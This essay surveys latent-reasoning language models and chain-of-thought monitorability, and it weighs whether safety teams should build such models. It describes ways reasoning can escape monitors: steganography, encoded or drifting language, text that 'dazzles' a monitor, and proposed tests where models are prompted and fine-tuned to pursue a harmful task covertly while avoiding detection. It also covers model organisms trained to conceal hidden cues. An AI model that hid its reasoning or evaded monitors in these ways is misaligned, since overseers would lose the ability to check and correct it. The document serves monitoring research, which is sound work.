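# Building latent reasoners in order to learn how to monitor and interpret them

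## What a latent reasoner is

A latent reasoner is a language model designed to do some of its reasoning in internal vectors, long lists of numbers that it feeds back into itself without turning them into words. Mainstream reasoning models instead write out intermediate steps as text before they answer, and developers can have people or another model check that text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that reasoned in vectors would leave less text to check, or none. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed training small latent reasoners to learn how to inspect them before anyone depends on large ones.

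### How an ordinary model reasons in text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that leaves the top layer at the last position is called the last hidden state. An output layer converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which completes one forward pass. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs another forward pass on the longer text.

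Within a pass, information moves only up through the layers and forward through the text, so a result in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only through the token that the software picks. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can take one after another in a pass, however much it does in parallel. In *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, Rauno Arike counts five serial operations per layer in Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, which makes 470 per pass.

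A model can get past the limit by writing down intermediate results. For example, the solution to a word problem might run 10 ÷ 5 = 2, then 2 × 2 = 4, then 6 × 4 = 24. Once the model has written the 4, the next pass can use it from the bottom layer onward. A chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes for itself before it answers) of 1,000 tokens links 1,000 passes, which allows up to 470,000 operations in sequence by Arike's count.

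The same fact makes the text useful to an overseer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a task needing more sequential steps than one pass can hold will force part of the reasoning into the text. They add that people should be able to understand this text, because models learn their tokens by predicting human writing, so the tokens should mean roughly what they mean to us. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or another model read the text for signs of misbehaviour, depends on both points. Neither guarantees that the text gives a full account of the reasoning. A short piece of reasoning may fit inside one pass and never be written down, and Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, point to evidence that a model can omit the factor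 that decided its answer.

### Continuous thoughts

In one family of latent reasoners, the last hidden state becomes the next input. The best-known example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues built at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They criticized written reasoning because the model uses about the same computation on every token, although most tokens only keep the prose fluent and a few require hard planning.

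In Coconut, a marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. The model then skips the output layer and feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token embedding. Each vector fed back this way is called a continuous thought. After a fixed number of these, a second marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decides when to stop thinking. It did about as well, and they kept the fixed number for simplicity.

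After ordinary training, a model has never received its own hidden states as inputs, so Hao and colleagues start with written reasoning and remove it in stages. The model first trains on complete written chains. At stage *k*, *k* × *c* continuous thoughts replace the first *k* written steps, where *c* is the number of thoughts per step. With *c* = 2 in the example above, stage one replaces "10 ÷ 5 = 2" with two thoughts and leaves the other two steps in writing. By stage three, six thoughts replace all three steps before the answer.

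Training scores the model only on the text that remains after the thoughts. Because the model doesn't pick tokens between thoughts, training corrections can pass back through the thoughts and change them. Hao and colleagues state that this objective encourages thoughts to help predict later reasoning, without requiring them to preserve the steps they replaced. We therefore can't assume that the first two thoughts mean "10 ÷ 5 = 2". The method is also slow to train, because *n* thoughts require *n* + 1 passes in sequence.

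*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the feedback loop but changes the training. Shen and colleagues suspected that Coconut lagged behind written reasoning because a model could forget things, or learn them incompletely, between one training stage and the next. CODI trains a single network in two roles at once. As the teacher, it learns to write out the reasoning and the answer. As the student, it receives only the question, produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. An extra term in the training objective trains the student's hidden vectors to match the teacher's at every layer, but only at the token just before the answer (the colon in "The answer is:"). The rationale is that by then the teacher's vectors have absorbed the effect of the whole written chain. Shen and colleagues also delete the last written step from the teacher's chain, because the teacher could otherwise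 copy the result from it (the 24 in "6 × 4 = 24") and the student would be matching a copied result.

On GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic word problems, CODI built on GPT-2 small scored 43.7%. The same model scored 44.1% when it wrote out its steps and 19.1% when it answered directly. Shen and colleagues quote 34.1% for Coconut from the original paper. On the larger Llama 3.2 1B, CODI scored 55.6% and written reasoning 61.6%, a wider gap. CODI ran about 2.7 times as fast as the written version. These results come from small models on easy problems, and although *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests both methods on models of up to four billion parameters, that is still very small by commercial standards.

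That paper summarises CODI as aligning student and teacher "at specific reasoning steps", but Shen and colleagues describe aligning them at the one token before the answer. The computation can be divided among the six thoughts in any way that yields the right vectors at that token. A thought therefore need not correspond to a written step, which makes it harder to guess what any one thought represents.

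### Looped layers

Looped transformers do the extra steps between one token and the next. The model runs the same block of layers several times before it emits a token, starting each run from the vectors that the previous run produced. It still writes text, but it does more sequential computation before each token, without the extra parameters that more layers would need. Wang and colleagues mention speculation that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has this kind of design.

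They also give the formula for counting the layers that a vector passes through on its way to a token:

effective depth = fixed layers + loops × looped layers

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model with two fixed layers at the bottom, four looped layers in the middle and two fixed layers at the top. With 32 loops, these eight layers give an effective depth of 4 + 32 × 4 = 132. The middle block starts from random numbers and receives the embedded text again on every loop, which Geiping and colleagues say is necessary for stability. They draw the number of loops at random for each training step, with an average of about 32, so that the finished model works at many depths and a user can choose more loops for harder questions. To save memory, they send training corrections back through only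 the last eight loops.

Ouro runs its full stack of layers four times. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, a project led from ByteDance, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one version with 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers and another with 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers. The formula gives 0 + 4 × 24 = 96 for the smaller model and 0 + 4 × 48 = 192 for the larger. The team began with eight loops but cut the number to four because the training loss spiked and oscillated. They then made the larger model by duplicating the 24 layers they had already trained.

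Ouro also has an exit gate, a small component that estimates after each loop whether to stop. In the first phase of training, the model makes a prediction after every loop, and the objective weights each prediction's error by the gate's probability of stopping there. With this objective alone, the probability collapses onto the later loops. They predict a little better, so the gate assigns them more probability, which gives them more training and improves them further. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues add a term that rewards the gate for spreading its probability over the loops. In the second phase, they freeze the rest of the model and train the gate to continue only where another loop reduces the error by more than a small threshold. In use, the model stops once the accumulated probability of exit passes a level the user sets.

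Performance does not increase in proportion to depth. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) reports experiments on a four-layer model looped between one and twelve times, in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of effective depth. If that pattern continued, each doubling of depth would add about the same number of points, so going from 96 to 192 layers would improve accuracy about as much as going from 48 to 96.

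The two families also require different resources to build. Coconut and CODI start from an existing model and need written reasoning to learn from; Shen and colleagues used 385,000 short worked problems. Huginn and Ouro don't need written reasoning to learn to loop, but they were trained from scratch, on 800 billion and 7.7 trillion tokens respectively. A small safety team can afford to build the first kind but probably not the second, though it can study looped models that others have released.

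### How much a vector can carry

A vector also has room for far more information than a token. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Arike takes a similar comparison from the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* and lists the information lost in producing a token as the first argument for expecting companies to move away from text.

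The larger figure is an upper limit on what the vector can store, not a measure of how much the model puts into it or how much a later layer can get out. Much of the space may hold redundant detail or noise. Arike also gives the counterargument that tokens may capture the distinctions that matter between vectors, in which case the information they discard is mostly superfluous. In an ordinary transformer, attention already passes rich vectors from earlier positions to later ones at the same depth. The bottleneck is the route from the top layers back to the bottom ones, which both families of latent reasoner widen.

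### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind define opaque serial depth, a measure of how much a model can do in sequence without writing anything readable. Counting layers is too crude, because engineers draw layer boundaries differently and an attention layer involves more steps than a simple linear one. Instead, they use a tool from complexity theory and treat the model as a circuit of elementary operations, each taking at most two inputs. Some points in the circuit count as readable, such as the tokens the model writes. For each readable point, they take the length of the longest path back to the previous readable points, using whichever circuit for the same function makes that length smallest. The largest of these values is the model's opaque serial depth. They limit circuit size because a giant lookup table could otherwise replace any computation with a very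 shallow one.

Their worked example is a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first layer takes one multiplication and one activation step, so 2. The second takes a multiplication, two rounds of addition to sum four numbers in pairs, and an activation, so 4. The output takes a multiplication and two rounds of addition, so 3. The total is 9. Nobody can find the best circuit for a real model, so in practice the method yields upper bounds: 4,490 for Google's Gemma 3 1B at its maximum text length, and 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B. Text length itself contributes only 120 of the 4,490, which means that an ordinary transformer gains very little serial depth from a longer context. (These totals count elementary operations. They are not comparable with Arike's 470 matrix-sized operations or with Ouro's 192 layers.)

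Latent reasoning either removes readable points from a model's computation or lengthens the path between them. With four loops, Ouro's path is roughly four times as long as a single pass through the stack, and it grows no further because the model then produces a token. In Coconut, each additional thought adds another full pass, so six thoughts put about seven passes between the question and the first readable word. Depth therefore grows with the length of the thinking, whereas an ordinary model can add depth this way only by writing text.

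All this assumes that a continuous thought is unreadable, and the two main papers on the measure treat that assumption differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adopt it for their calculation but say it is unclear whether it holds. One of their tests counts a point in the circuit as readable if someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, and continuous thoughts might pass if they could be translated well enough. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), writing for the safety organisation Redwood Research in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, judge readability by how the model was trained. They count a point as readable if pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, and nobody has since enlarged the range of possible outputs or retrained the model to treat those outputs as another kind of data. Coconut fails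 this test because it enlarges the range of outputs from a list of tokens to a continuous space.

Under this stricter rule, successful decoding would never lower a latent reasoner's score. This lets a company work out the score from its plans, before it trains anything. The drawback, which Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score ignores how ordinary later training changes the text, so a model whose written reasoning has decayed into gibberish scores the same as one that writes clearly. It seems best to treat the score as a measure of how much unread reasoning a design allows, and to look elsewhere for evidence of how the model uses that capacity.

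### Other ways for reasoning to stay hidden

A model's reasoning can be unreadable even if the model wasn't designed to reason latently. Arike and colleagues drew up the taxonomy in *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* because safety researchers kept misunderstanding one another. Some used "neuralese" to mean endless chains of recurrent vectors, while others used it to mean an alien language made of tokens. Arike and colleagues use the word only for reasoning of arbitrary depth in vectors, which recurrence makes possible.

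Every transformer also does some reasoning that it doesn't write down. A model that completes "17 × 6 =" correctly without showing any working has computed the answer inside its layers. The taxonomy's term for the important cases is hidden parallelized reasoning, where the model works out steps in parallel in its vectors without writing them out. It can work out many steps at once this way, but its number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence. In encoded reasoning, the model's reasoning is in the text, but the monitor cannot decode it. The model may use steganography, hiding a second message in innocent-looking sentences, or its language may drift into compressed, mixed or invented forms. Arike and colleagues want people to stop calling this drift neuralese. The last category, dazzling, covers text that the monitor can read but that misleads it into judging the model's behaviour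 benign.

Whether today's small latent reasoners count as neuralese under the taxonomy's definition depends on how much recurrence it requires. The researcher Fabien Roger sets the threshold at more than 100,000 heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, without a readable bottleneck, and Arike lowers it to 10,000. At five operations per layer, Ouro-2.6B performs about 960 before each token with its four loops, and it would need 42 loops to pass even the lower threshold. Shallow looping like this is latent reasoning by design but falls well short of neuralese in Arike's sense, which is one reason arguments about whether a company has "gone neuralese" tend not to be resolved.

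Researchers can partly separate the other categories by experiment. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test for each of three faults. If the model still answers correctly without its chain of thought, the text was a justification after the fact. If meaningless filler works as well as the real text, the reasoning happened internally. If a paraphrase with the same meaning breaks the reasoning, the exact wording carried information beyond its ordinary meaning. All three tests edit text, so they suit a looped model that writes out its reasoning. Coconut's latent mode has no text to edit, so researchers have to examine or alter the vectors themselves.

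### The basic tools

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from a model's internal vectors. In Goodfire's *reasoning theater*, for instance, probes predict a model's final multiple-choice answer while the model is still writing its reasoning. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

The logit lens needs no training. Researchers pass an internal vector through the model's own output layer to see which words the vector is closest to. They can apply it to a continuous thought, although Hao and colleagues point out that Coconut's thoughts are not meant to map back to words. Ouro suits the method better because it is trained to make a prediction after every loop. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applies the lens to Huginn and suggests activation patching as a next step.

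Activation patching tests cause and effect. Researchers run the model on two problems, replace a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from the other, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. If a thought holds the intermediate result 4, swapping in a thought that holds 5 should change the answer from 24 to 30.

A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault, such as a tendency to follow a hidden cue, to test whether a detection method finds it. The term comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for organisms that are harder to study.

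## The case for building latent reasoners, and what could be learned without building them

Some researchers study latent reasoners even though they would prefer that companies never adopted them. In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues strongly favour keeping chains of thought readable, but they also want researchers to prepare interpretability methods for latent reasoners, and test them hard, in case such models become standard. *Latent reasoning oracles research notes*, on iter.ca, gives a roughly 20% chance that frontier models will reason partly or wholly in vectors within five years, and argues that the world should pay somewhat more attention to interpreting such models.

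Neither source spells the argument out in full. As a case for training latent reasoners, it seems to need five premises:

1. Laboratories will deploy latent reasoners, or are likely enough to do so that preparation is worthwhile.
2. Researchers cannot develop tools for reading latent reasoners without latent reasoners to work on.
3. The latent reasoners that others have released are not enough for this work.
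4. Lessons from small latent reasoners carry over to large ones.
5. The gain in safety exceeds the capability spillover, meaning the extent to which the research also helps others build more capable systems.

The first premise doesn't have to be certain, since a 20% chance of losing the main way to check a model's reasoning could justify some modest preparation. The last two premises are hard to satisfy together, because a larger and more capable test model makes the lessons more likely to carry over but also reveals more to anyone who wants to build such models for profit.

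*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, by the developer behind iter.ca, makes the dissenting case that latent reasoners could turn out to be safer than models that think in text. The developer estimates an 80% chance that the main point is false and still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse, but gives three reasons in its favour. First, a model can easily write a misleading chain of thought, whereas a continuous thought has no readable version that the model could make misleading. Second, a model that learns to mislead in its chain of thought might become dishonest more generally, and keeping its thoughts more separate from its text might reduce that risk. Third, a few vectors replace many sentences, which leaves less to inspect. The case depends on researchers being able to build good tools for reading the vectors, so it also gives them a reason to work on those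 tools.

### Keeping text, setting norms, or waiting

One alternative to building latent reasoners is to keep laboratories from wanting to switch to them. Aether (2025), an independent group that studies the safety of agents built on language models, has made this a priority. It argues that the field should worry less about whether a chain of thought is a complete causal account and more about whether it helps a monitor in high-stakes situations. Recent models write out more of their thinking than earlier ones did, so a monitor gains more by reading it. Aether also wants to lower the "safety tax" of readable reasoning, which is the added expense or lost performance a developer accepts by insisting on it. The group cites Coconut, DeepSeek's stated interest in alternatives to the transformer, and new recurrent designs as signs that developers might move away from reasoning in text. They would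 have less reason to do so if the safety tax were low. Among neglected projects, Aether is most interested in better measures of monitorability and in training methods that make reasoning traces more faithful and legible.

This work helps with models that people already use, which is a large advantage over preparing for models that may never arrive. Its weakness is that Aether can reduce the disadvantages of staying with text but can't change how much developers would gain from latent reasoning. If those gains turn out to be large, keeping the disadvantages of text small won't be enough to decide what developers choose.

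Another alternative is to press for a norm of reporting how monitorable models are. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers create standard monitorability evaluations and report the results in the documents that accompany their models. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes further by asking companies to regularly report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model that at least matches the best public models of six months earlier. The reports would cover internal prototypes, partly because a company can abandon an architecture more easily early in its research. Outside evaluators would verify the reports, but might not need to see the architecture. Interviews with employees, and a way for employees to report false statements, might be enough. Companies would also publish a policy saying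 which architectures they think could damage monitorability and what evidence would persuade them that a particular one doesn't.

Redwood's proposal does not call for a ban, and the evidence it asks for can come only from models that somebody has built. In one of its suggested tests, a model works on an ordinary task while covertly pursuing a harmful one, and researchers measure how often a monitor catches it. They first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then optimise the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to hide better. Companies would build the models and give outsiders access to them, which would provide far more realistic test models than outsiders could train themselves. But companies would have to agree to this, and Redwood acknowledges that they would give up some intellectual property.

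The cheapest strategy is to wait for others to release latent reasoners and study those. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* reports what one person found in 30 hours with the looped model Huginn, without training anything. The ordinary logit lens produced little that made sense. The author then passed each vector through Huginn's fixed top layers before reading it, since these layers normally prepare the looped block's output for conversion into words. The lens then showed answers forming over the loops. For 732 + 359, the model's top prediction for one part of the answer changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23. The model gave the correct total of 1,091 after 32 loops, but would have been wrong if stopped after 16.

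Another group had independently made almost the same adjustment, which suggests that researchers can adapt some tools quickly once they have a model to try them on. The project was exploratory, though, and did not test whether changing the vectors would change the answer.

Waiting also leaves researchers dependent on what developers choose to disclose. The developer behind iter.ca thinks good open latent reasoners may be released without details of how they were trained, just as Meta doesn't publish its models' training data. A decoder that needs the original written reasoning for comparison would be useless on such a model. And if a company deploys a latent reasoner before anyone outside has seen one like it, at first nobody will have checked whether the tools for monitoring it work.

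These strategies are compatible, so the case for building latent reasoners has to be that doing so yields something the others can't.

### What ordinary models can stand in for

Researchers can develop some tools for interpreting latent reasoners without building one. The logit lens, probes and activation patching all came out of work on ordinary models, and Cywinski and colleagues applied them to a CODI model without inventing a new technique. But researchers need a latent reasoner to find out whether a tool still works on one. The standard logit lens, for example, performed poorly on Huginn, and no amount of success on ordinary transformers would have predicted that or suggested the repair.

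Ordinary models do reason without writing, however, and researchers can study this directly. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), from Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and UC Berkeley, tests models on two-hop questions, which need two facts, such as who performed "Imagine" and whom that person married. A correct answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have seen the two facts together, or the whole answer, in its training text. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 sets of facts, each consisting of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on them. The training data included worked two-hop questions for 450 of the sets, so that the models could learn to combine facts, and only the separate facts for the other 243.

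On those 243 sets, the models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

The order in which a model stores facts doesn't seem to explain this failure. A model that looks up birthplaces in layer 10 and spouses in layer 20 would struggle to say where someone's spouse was born, because it would identify the spouse only after passing the layer where it needed the name. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained Llama 3 to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts higher up, and it still failed. Adding a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse partway through the computation didn't help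 either. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

In other versions of the task, however, Llama 3 could answer some two-hop questions without writing out its reasoning. It could do so when both facts appeared in the same training document or the same prompt, and it could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught it that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 groups of invented facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored roughly 64% if it had always combined the facts it could recall.

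Shortcuts can't explain this result, so it is good evidence that an ordinary model can carry out two steps of reasoning internally. Researchers can therefore study short stretches of hidden reasoning without building a new kind of model. They need to be careful about what they infer, though, because a small change in how the model encountered the facts raised its accuracy from chance to well above chance.

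The study also gives a reason to think that ordinary models are a poor substitute for latent reasoners. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty comes from having to use an intermediate result as both an output and an input. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce Hay as an output. To look up where Hay was born, it needs Hay as an input, and its internal vector for the output may not work as one. Writing the name down solves the problem, because the next pass reads it like any other word. Latent reasoners have other ways around it. Training shapes a continuous thought to serve as the input to another pass, and a looped model can use the same layers again. If this is right, a tool for monitoring latent reasoners would have to read representations that researchers have little opportunity to practise on in ordinary models.

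Balesni and colleagues also warn against treating two-hop recall as a model of dangerous reasoning. A model working out how to exploit a flawed reward, or what its evaluators want to see, may have most of the relevant facts in its context, so the hidden steps may be easier for it than answering trivia questions. They recommend testing whether agents can complete harmful tasks without written reasoning. The models in their study are also old. Wang and colleagues cite reports from September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra does well on multi-hop questions and solves complex problems without a chain of thought. Outsiders suspect that Astra has looped layers, so we can't tell from its results how much ordinary models have improved.

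Researchers can also study encoded reasoning in ordinary models. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, while still answering in plain English. They found that the logit lens could translate the hidden reasoning effectively from the internal vectors alone. This is an attractive test because researchers can score the tool against a known correct translation, and the model has 20 times as many parameters as Huginn. But the model still writes a token after every pass, so its reasoning goes through enciphered text. A tool that passes this test may fail on vectors that never corresponded to a written token.

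### What others have released

If a researcher does need latent reasoners, the next question is whether the existing ones will do. Among looped models, those most useful for comparison are these:

| Model | Parameters | Loops | Effective depth in layers | Training stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | Mean of 32 in training, up to 64 in use | 132 at 32 loops, 260 at 64 | Base model |
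| Ouro-Thinking | 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion | 4 by default | 96 and 192 | Further training for reasoning |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 2 | 44 | Further training, with a focus on agent tasks |

A base model has learned to predict text but has had no later training to follow instructions or reason at length. Loopie, from July 2026, is much larger than these three, with 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for any one token. It also loops twice.

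The number of loops alone does not show how deep a model's computation is. Nanbeige is a looped model, but its 44 effective layers are fewer than half the 94 in Qwen3-235B, an ordinary model. Researchers can use Nanbeige to study whether looping itself changes how a model writes its reasoning, but they can learn little from it about very deep hidden computation. Huginn allows many more loops, but each one covers only four layers, and the model is weak. No model in this group is both large and able to run many loops.

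Wang and colleagues ran into these limits in October 2026 when they wanted to measure how loop depth affects monitorability. They complain that open looped models come from few families, are small and are mostly base models. They tried Huginn, but it rarely made meaningful use of the hints they gave it and didn't reliably follow instructions to hide them, so it couldn't serve in their main experiments. Ouro was the only family they found with both strong reasoning and an adjustable number of loops. (They list Nanbeige among the adjustable models in one passage, but treat its depth as fixed in their experiments.)

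Even Ouro limited what Wang and colleagues could test. With two loops it repeated itself too often on hard tasks, so they compared four loops with six and eight. They also left out agent and coding tasks because these were too difficult for open looped models. That is a serious gap for safety research, since an agent with tools has more chances to do harm than a model answering a quiz. They acknowledge that findings from this one model family may be peculiar to Ouro.

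The supply of continuous-thought models is worse. According to *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing*, the best public ones are about the size of GPT-2 and specialise in narrow tasks. That slightly understates the size, since the best one the developer behind iter.ca could find was a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has roughly ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. But that model answers school arithmetic problems, and the developer found no public model that did well on a diverse range of tasks. The concept of scheming doesn't make sense for a model that only multiplies and adds, so the developer would prefer to train one on natural-language tasks.

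These models have another problem as test objects. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* reports that Coconut and CODI often don't need their continuous thoughts, and that on logical reasoning problems they can reach the same answers without them. If a model would have given the same answer anyway, a tool that reads its thoughts correctly may still miss the computation that produced the answer. This also weakens the suggestion that latent reasoning is hard to fake because the thoughts are all the reasoning there is, since some of the computation may happen elsewhere in the network.

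Released models therefore seem insufficient for answering several important questions. They are more likely to be enough for simple ones, such as whether a lens can follow arithmetic through Huginn's loops, which can be tested in a week.

### Three meanings of "build"

Building a latent reasoner can mean quite different things. The most modest is to retrain a published small model with a published method. Cywinski and colleagues did this with CODI and Llama 3.2 1B to find out whether the continuous thoughts helped at all, a question that a released model may not be enough to answer. Shen and colleagues had compared CODI with a separate model that learned only to answer directly. But CODI also learns from written reasoning, so its advantage over that model might come from this extra training rather than from the continuous thoughts.

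Cywinski and colleagues trained a single model to answer directly, write out its reasoning or use six continuous thoughts, depending on a marker in the prompt. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, the model scored 36.7% when it answered directly, 41.6% with continuous thoughts and 42.1% with written reasoning. On MultiArith, another arithmetic test, continuous thoughts raised the score from 67.8% to 83.3%. Continuous thoughts made no real difference on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge. The arithmetic problems are therefore better suited to studying continuous thoughts that improve the model's answers. Training took ten passes over about 40 million tokens, for a total of around one two-thousandth of the 800 billion tokens used to train Huginn.

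A more ambitious kind of building gives a known architecture a new behaviour. The obvious example is a model organism, such as an Ouro model trained to follow a hidden cue and conceal it. The case for building is strongest here, because researchers who plant a fault can check an auditor's findings against what they planted. Waiting for better public models won't make that possible, because however good those models become, their developers won't know every fault in them. Redwood Research's proposal includes this kind of experiment, with auditors trying to work out what a model organism does wrong, when it does it and which training caused it. Redwood also points out that a realistic organism should be as hard to audit as a commercial model, which is hard to achieve while keeping a known explanation for its behaviour. Training a continuous-thought model on language tasks, as the developer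 behind iter.ca proposes, is another example of this kind of building.

The most ambitious kind of building is to invent a new architecture or make an existing one work at a much larger scale. If continuous thoughts in the released models are often idle and the looped models can't handle agent tasks, a safety team might be tempted to build better ones. The team might also be tempted to build a bigger model because it would leave less doubt about whether lessons from small models apply to large ones.

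But a team that succeeded would have solved the problems that now hold latent reasoning back. For example, safety researchers who found a way to train Ouro stably with its original eight loops would have removed an obstacle for every company considering the design, whatever they learned about monitoring it. Such a project would also need far more money than the smaller ones. If a company has already built a large latent reasoner, getting access to that model, as Redwood proposes, would be better than building a second one. The argument from preparation supports retraining small models and planting known behaviours in them, but not advancing the architecture.

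The boundary isn't always clear. Applying CODI's published recipe to a 70-billion-parameter model would technically count as retraining, but if it worked, it would be the first public demonstration that the recipe works at that size. It seems more useful to ask what a company's engineers would learn from the result than whether the method was already published.

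## Whether laboratories will deploy latent reasoners, and how soon

Until September 2026, people could only forecast that laboratories would deploy latent reasoners. Then a news report claimed that OpenAI had built its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with looped layers. People had been debating whether a leading company would do this, and now they debated how far OpenAI had taken the approach and whether others would take it further.

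### What researchers had asked of developers

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations jointly argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that a monitor can learn something from a model's written reasoning because hard tasks force the model to write it out. They added that on easier tasks a model may do so only because of a tendency that could disappear.

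Korbak and colleagues cited the papers on Coconut and Huginn, and warned that models with new architectures like these might not have to put any of their thoughts into words. They also listed ways an ordinary model's text could become less useful for monitoring, such as heavier reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful answers) or grading the chain of thought itself.

The researchers asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) and take them into account when deciding what to train or deploy. They suggested that a developer with a new architecture might consider whether to proceed and, if it deployed the model, record its decision in the system card. They cautioned against firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form, because some ways of supervising reasoning might make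 models safer overall. The statement listed latent reasoning as a danger but didn't prohibit it, and because the researchers signed as individuals, it didn't bind any company.

### Why companies might switch, or stay with text

Rauno Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, written before Astra, gives six arguments for expecting a switch and seven against. The most persuasive argument for a switch, apart from the information a model loses when it picks a token, is about how companies divide their training budgets. They first train a model to predict existing text (pre-training) and later reward it for solving problems (part of post-training). Arike estimates that until recently laboratories spent about 100 times as much on pre-training, but the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply roughly equal amounts.

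The balance between pre-training and post-training matters because recurrence mainly slows pre-training. An ordinary transformer can process every token of a document at once, since each layer needs only lower-layer results from earlier tokens. If the last hidden state for each token has to feed into the next, the model must finish one token before it can start another. In post-training, the reward usually applies to the whole answer, which the model has to generate one token at a time anyway, so recurrence slows training much less.

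This loss of parallel training also seems to be the best reason to expect models to keep reasoning in text. Arike mentions partial workarounds, such as adding recurrence only after pre-training, as Coconut does, but none had worked at scale when he wrote. However, the problem affects feedback from one token to the next and has little effect on looped layers, because a looped model can run its first loop on every token of the document at once, then its second, and so on. It is therefore unsurprising that looping is the first kind of latent reasoning to reach a flagship model.

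Looping does face another obstacle on Arike's list, training time. Each loop lengthens every training step, and companies rarely let a training run exceed six months because they want to use newer hardware and methods. If each step takes twice as long, the model gets half as many steps in the same period, and larger batches of examples can make up for this only up to a point.

Nanbeige's developers ran into this trade-off with their small open model, which loops twice. According to Raschka, who publishes explanations of model architectures, they found that two passes worked best, and that further passes added barely any gain and made training much slower and more expensive. Huginn averaged 32 loops in training, but Loopie, which is several times larger, also uses two. This is some reason to doubt that companies will quickly move to hundreds of loops, though nobody outside the companies can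 tell whether the same trade-off holds for the largest models.

Readable reasoning also has commercial value for companies. Arike points out that engineers use it to find out why a model ignored an instruction, and that some systems for blocking misuse depend on reading what a model writes. He doubts that safety alone would keep laboratories using text-based reasoning for long if neuralese models were much more capable.

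He cites a prediction market, created by Fabien Roger, that put the chance of early transformative AI relying mainly on text at 47%, and he was slightly more optimistic about text himself. The market is hard to compare with the 20% forecast from iter.ca, which seems to imply that a switch is less likely, because they define a switch differently. Under Roger's threshold, a shallow looped model easily counts as relying on text. The iter.ca forecast includes models that reason only partly in vectors, and on a loose reading, Astra may already have fulfilled it.

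### The report on Astra and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026, The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its Astra model. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) traces the claim to one anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. The technique was meant to get more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, which would have less need to write notes to itself.

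Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". His main fear was that OpenAI would increase the hidden reasoning until the model hardly needed text. His colleague Buck Shlegeris similarly wrote that OpenAI would now be able to increase the recurrence massively. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) warned that the new techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible.

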